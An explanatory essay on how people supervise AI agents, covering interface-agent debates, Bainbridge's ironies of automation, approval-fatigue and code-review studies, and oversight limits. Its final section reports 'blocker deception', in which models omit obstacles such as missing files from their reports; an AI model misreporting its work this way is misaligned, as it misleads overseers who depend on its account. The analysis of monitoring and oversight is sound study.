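If a program looks or talks like a person, people may misjudge what it can do. Norman had seen this with speech recognition, where people assumed that a program that recognised spoken words also understood the language, which is a far harder task. This led him to warn about humanlike agents, which he thought manufacturers would be tempted to advertise as friendly characters with names.

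Some people considered a humanlike agent immoral because it made a false promise. Norman thought such an agent was acceptable as long as there was no deception. He wanted the way a program presented itself to reflect its abilities accurately.

Shneiderman was much more hostile to humanlike agents. He thought they deceived users, made them anxious, and weakened their sense of responsibility. He also thought they took away users' satisfaction in having done the job themselves, and misled designers, who would leave out important controls because they imagined the agent would understand. The organisers of CHI 97, where the second debate took place, said a central part of the case for direct manipulation was that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman also pointed to commercial failures, including chatty bank machines, the Postal Buddy and Microsoft's Bob.

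Those failures show that people disliked particular products, which may have had other faults. Milewski and Lewis took a more favourable view of faces, which they thought could convey how competent an agent is. The Media Laboratory's cartoon face did this to a limited extent with its unsure expression. A user can take in an expression faster than a number, but the face could be no more accurate than the formula behind it. For example, it would have looked completely confident when the assistant accepted the invitation that made the research head chair of the budget committee.

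Shneiderman's prediction about language has held up less well than his warning about faces. In 1997 he said that conversing with computers in natural language had not succeeded, and that direct manipulation was the technology that had survived. He expected speech to remain useful mainly in special cases, such as for disabled users or people whose hands were busy. Programs such as ChatGPT have since made typed conversation an ordinary way to use a computer. These programs can seem like a person even without a face, because they answer in fluent sentences and call themselves "I".

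### The same dispute in 2026

In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) still objects to calling these systems "agents". He thinks the word has raised computers to the level of people and caused many misconceptions. In his view, people have goals and intentions, and a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". The abstract of his March 2026 keynote for CHIIR (2026), a conference on how people search for information, describes supertools as software that enhances human abilities, builds users' confidence in themselves and clarifies responsibility.

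Shneiderman still sees a place for automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from HCIL, the laboratory he founded at Maryland, presents a framework in which a system can combine a high level of human control with a high level of automation. One example is a modern camera that focuses automatically, shows the user where it has focused and lets her move the point. A camera like this would probably have saved Wexelblat's photographs.

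Shneiderman proposes putting control panels beside the chat window. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so never ask for. Buttons, menus and sliders would show users their options, which people recognise more easily than they recall. The user would still begin with a request in ordinary language, and AI could set the defaults and make recommendations. This is a considerable change from 1997, when he dismissed natural language, and it comes close to Maes's idea of an agent working inside FilmFinder.

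Chirag Shah, who studies information seeking, told Shneiderman that "just a tool" might understate what is at stake. Shah thought that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know and make it harder to see who is accountable, because companies deploy them as if they had agency of their own. He preferred the word "supertool".

In the January 2025 interview, Maes criticised engineers and also said that misplaced confidence leads users to trust answers from AI when they shouldn't. She takes a position close to Shneiderman's in MIT Media Lab's *Mr. Maeda's Cozy AI Kitchen*, where she says that AI research should aim for tools that help people make better decisions, not machines that surpass or replace them.

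Shneiderman and Maes were due to debate again at the UIST conference in Detroit on 4 November 2026. The organisers wrote in their announcement that neither side had "won". Direct manipulation had remained the basis of touch screens and creative tools, while Maes's agents had arrived under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots.

Shneiderman's control panels would help most at the start of a job, when the user is deciding what to ask for. Ryen White, whose work on AI search agents Shneiderman had discussed in his keynote, wrote to him afterwards that the control of agents was especially interesting now that AI could take on long, complex tasks. Even if a research head sets every slider correctly, she will come back after three hours to a long list of the agent's actions and have to decide which to check.

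## How much a person can supervise

The research head may not be able to read the whole list. If the agent took 400 actions in three hours and she can check two a minute, checking them all would take 200 minutes, longer than the agent spent on the job. She will have to skim the list, sample it or accept the agent's summary. The designers of the 1990s argued over which controls a user should have, and mostly assumed that she could use them. A busy person may lack the attention, time or knowledge to use them, and may have to rely on the agent's own account of what happened.

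### The operator who no longer does the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often thought human operators were unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. Operators kept whatever the designers could not automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

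Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the plant swings around the target. After a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The task is also harder than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. The operator also needs time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency may not allow that.

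Suppose the research head's assistant has arranged her meetings for two years and then stops working in the first week of term, when there are the most meetings to arrange. She has forgotten who teaches on Thursdays and which room the visitors need. Her successor, who has always had the assistant, never learned these things at all. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

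Bainbridge cited research by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log so they would stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

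Later research found that being busy is also a problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency, the tendency to monitor automation poorly, and found that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Almost everyone who uses an interface agent is in this position, since people delegate their mail so that they can do something else.

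The best-supported remedy is to have the user do the work from time to time. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. The research head could answer all her own invitations on Fridays. She would lose about a fifth of the time the assistant saves her, but she would stay in practice and could compare her answers with the ones it would have given. She might still miss invitations it wrongly accepted on other days.

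Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to give operators something to catch, because they would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, though few people would think to pay for training in a job their software does well.

### What people catch when they approve each step

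Another way to hold a user's attention is to make her approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission. That figure alone does not show that they were careless, because most commands are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99 per cent.

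Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring every command to pass the check and get the tester's approval would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

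The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also wanted to make the automatic check its default. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. However, users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

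Frequent requests also lead people to turn off the safeguard. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may often have wanted a different approach rather than spotted a danger, but they were evidently still reading the plans. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it covers something they have an opinion on. The research head would probably use her attention better by approving a policy for the week's invitations than by approving 40 replies one by one. However, in the experiment with plans for booking flights and paying bills, people also accepted plans that merely looked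 plausible.

The safest protection against dangers a user is likely to miss is one that doesn't depend on her attention. A sandbox, for example, isolates the agent from anything it could damage. Anthropic's engineers consider sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new ability. An agent that answers invitations also can't be fully isolated, because it needs to reach the outside world to be useful.

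### Whether experienced users stop supervising

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy suggests that some people shift from approving an agent's actions to interrupting it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more of Claude's turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops). Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent.

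Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving steps to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That reading is reasonable, since users who had stopped caring would presumably interrupt less.

The rise may have other causes. Users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt if they object, whereas users who approve every step can refuse one. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who were disappointed with Claude Code may also have quit long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group could have been unusually keen from the start.

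The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others came from users who thought Claude was slow or excessive, or who already had enough help to continue alone. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt about 3 per cent of turns to correct Claude or give it missing context. That could be excellent supervision if Claude goes wrong in 3 per cent of turns, but it would miss most mistakes if the figure were 20 per cent. A fall in interventions need not mean neglect either. Within Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

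A more direct test would put a known mistake into work that people are monitoring and count how many notice it. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command did this for people who approve each step. Without a similar result for monitoring, the evidence shows that many experienced users still intervene, but not that they do so at the right times. These users may have lost little by no longer approving each step, if approvals catch as few mistakes as the experiment suggests.

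Monitoring also gets harder as agents work for longer. Most of Claude Code's turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 in October 2025. That is longer than the half-hour that Mackworth's subjects could keep watching. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that with the automatic check, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Few people will watch for that long, and those who run several sessions at once cannot watch them all.

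An agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Like Bainbridge's alarm, this lets the user do something else until the agent calls her. It also has the alarm's weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that misunderstands a job without any sign of doubt will carry on.

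### More changes than reviewers can read

Software companies keep good records of what happens when agents produce more than people can check. A programmer normally submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

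The company reached its target. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as created by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that got a human review fell, but the total tripled, so the counts did not change in proportion to the shares. The last two columns of this table convert He and colleagues' percentages to counts, for every 100 pull requests at the start and for the roughly 310 that replaced them.

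| Pull requests with | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more changes than ever and commenting on more of them, but the number that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Automated reviewers made up most of the shortfall, as their coverage rose from about 19 per cent of pull requests to 84 per cent.

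The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it, but much weaker evidence that human review had been unnecessary. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have caught, people may never have caught many faults that lead to reversals, or the code may have improved. There may also be faults that nobody has found, which becomes more likely when fewer people read the code.

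A developer reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best solution, so He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. But they could not link fixes to particular files, and they acknowledge that neither measure covers defects in general, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. Both measures would also miss a fault that appears after a year.

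Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, which reversals do not measure. If the staff stop reading most of their own program, they could end up like Bainbridge's second generation of operators, responsible for a system they never learned to run.

Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. These reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

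Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. That inference is shaky, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, however carefully she looked, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and accept that they cannot rule this out. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which analyses the same data, reports no significant decline in how technically specific or constructive the comments were, so although reviewers wrote fewer comments, those comments seem to have been about as useful.

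Heavily automated work appears to get the least human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human colleagues reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors whose work showed strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. These contributors were therefore already getting less review than others before they had agents.

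Reviewers can use AI to cope with the volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found that 79 per cent used AI to understand pull requests and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved their attention. But the results do not show that AI review removes the difficulty, and it also adds something to check, since 89 per cent of developers checked whether the AI's comments were valid.

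Sorting the agent's actions by risk helps more than reading faster. Suppose 10 of its 400 actions were harmful and the research head has time to check 40. If she picks them at random, she can expect to find one harmful action. If a second program ranks the actions by risk and puts eight of the harmful ones in its top 40, she can find all eight. She should still check a few of the rest at random to learn what the ranking misses.

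If the number of risky actions keeps growing in proportion to the agent's output, even a perfect ranking will eventually give the user more than she can read. She then has to slow the agent down or decide to let some risky actions through. He and colleagues advise companies to make that decision in advance by choosing which changes may go ahead without human review and setting targets for how much review the others get.

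### Work the user could not have judged

More time would not help someone who can't tell good work from bad. The research head can judge a reply to an invitation at a glance. But if she asks the assistant to analyse the data for a paper and it chooses a statistical method she has never used, she can check whether the conclusion is plausible but may not notice that the analysis is faulty.

Bainbridge thought designers often gave operators an impossible task. They installed a computer because it could weigh more factors than a person could, and do it faster, then asked a person to check that it was deciding correctly. The operator could judge only whether its decisions looked acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it was unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagreed.

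Programming is relatively easy to supervise because people can test the result. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, and that people may be slower to move from approving to monitoring where checking requires the same expertise as doing the work. The evidence about experienced Claude Code users is therefore of little use in predicting how people would supervise an agent that drafts contracts.

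Even so, people seem to be less involved in the harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it impractical to approve each one, and they may come from more experienced users, so the difference need not reflect a lack of expertise. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and tended to count human involvement where there was none.

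He and colleagues cite more direct evidence that it is still mostly experienced developers who can evaluate and debug AI output, and that sustained reliance on AI can erode this ability. If so, the supply of competent supervisors could shrink as agents take over the work that used to train them. Hands-on practice also helps here, but only with work the person once knew how to do, so it won't teach the research head statistics.

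A person supervising an agent can ask for evidence that is easier to check than the work itself. For example, checking whether eight people are free at a proposed hour only requires looking at that hour in each calendar, while finding the hour requires comparing all eight calendars in full. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani writes that when programmers hand an agent a task with a clear goal, they shift towards checking evidence the agent can produce, such as automated tests, screenshots and the steps needed to reproduce a result.

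Such evidence works best for claims that something is possible or present. It is much harder to show that the agent has overlooked nothing, for instance that no better hour exists. The agent may also write tests only for the cases it thought of, and these will pass whether or not the program handles other cases. Someone other than the agent should choose at least some of the tests.

The research head could insist on a statistical method that her group understands, even if it makes slightly less use of the data. Similarly, Bainbridge recommended that when operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, at a rate they can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way to run the plant. This gives up some of the benefit of using a computer. The research head's other option is to pay a statistician to check the work,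 but she would then be managing two specialists whose work she cannot fully judge.

### What the agent leaves out of its report

A user who doesn't watch an agent work usually learns what happened from the agent itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception" and has a section on it.

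Suppose the research head asks her assistant to add up the spending of eight projects, and it cannot find one of the spreadsheets. It adds up the other seven and sends her the total without mentioning the missing one. Every figure in its report may be correct, and she has no reason to suspect that a spreadsheet is missing. If the assistant had told her, she could have sent it in a minute.

An omission like this matters most on difficult jobs. If the assistant runs into an obstacle in one job out of 20 and fails to mention it a fifth of the time, then out of 100 jobs, 95 have no obstacle and one has an obstacle that it leaves out. It therefore mentions no trouble in 96 reports, and about 1 per cent of those are misleading. If the work is harder and half the jobs run into an obstacle, but the assistant still leaves out a fifth of them, then 50 jobs have no obstacle and 10 have one that it doesn't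 mention. One in six of the reports that mention no trouble is now misleading. The research head would be wrong to trust such a report on a hard job just because similar reports on easy jobs have turned out to be true.

Bainbridge described a mechanical version of this problem. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. An assistant that works around a missing file hides the problem from its user in the same way, and a more resourceful assistant will find more workarounds.

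OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Instructions are easy to add and a sensible first step, but the user still depends on the agent to follow them. A fixed form might make the agent's reports easier to check. If every report has to include a line for files the assistant could not open, the assistant must either list them or write "none", which the research head can compare with other records.

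The program that runs the agent should keep those records, not the agent itself. It can log each file the agent tried to open and each error it received. Software can then compare the log with the agent's report and alert the research head when they disagree, so she doesn't have to read 400 entries. This would catch a failed attempt to open the eighth spreadsheet, but not a spreadsheet the agent never looked for. She should therefore give the agent a list of the eight projects before it starts, while she still remembers them.
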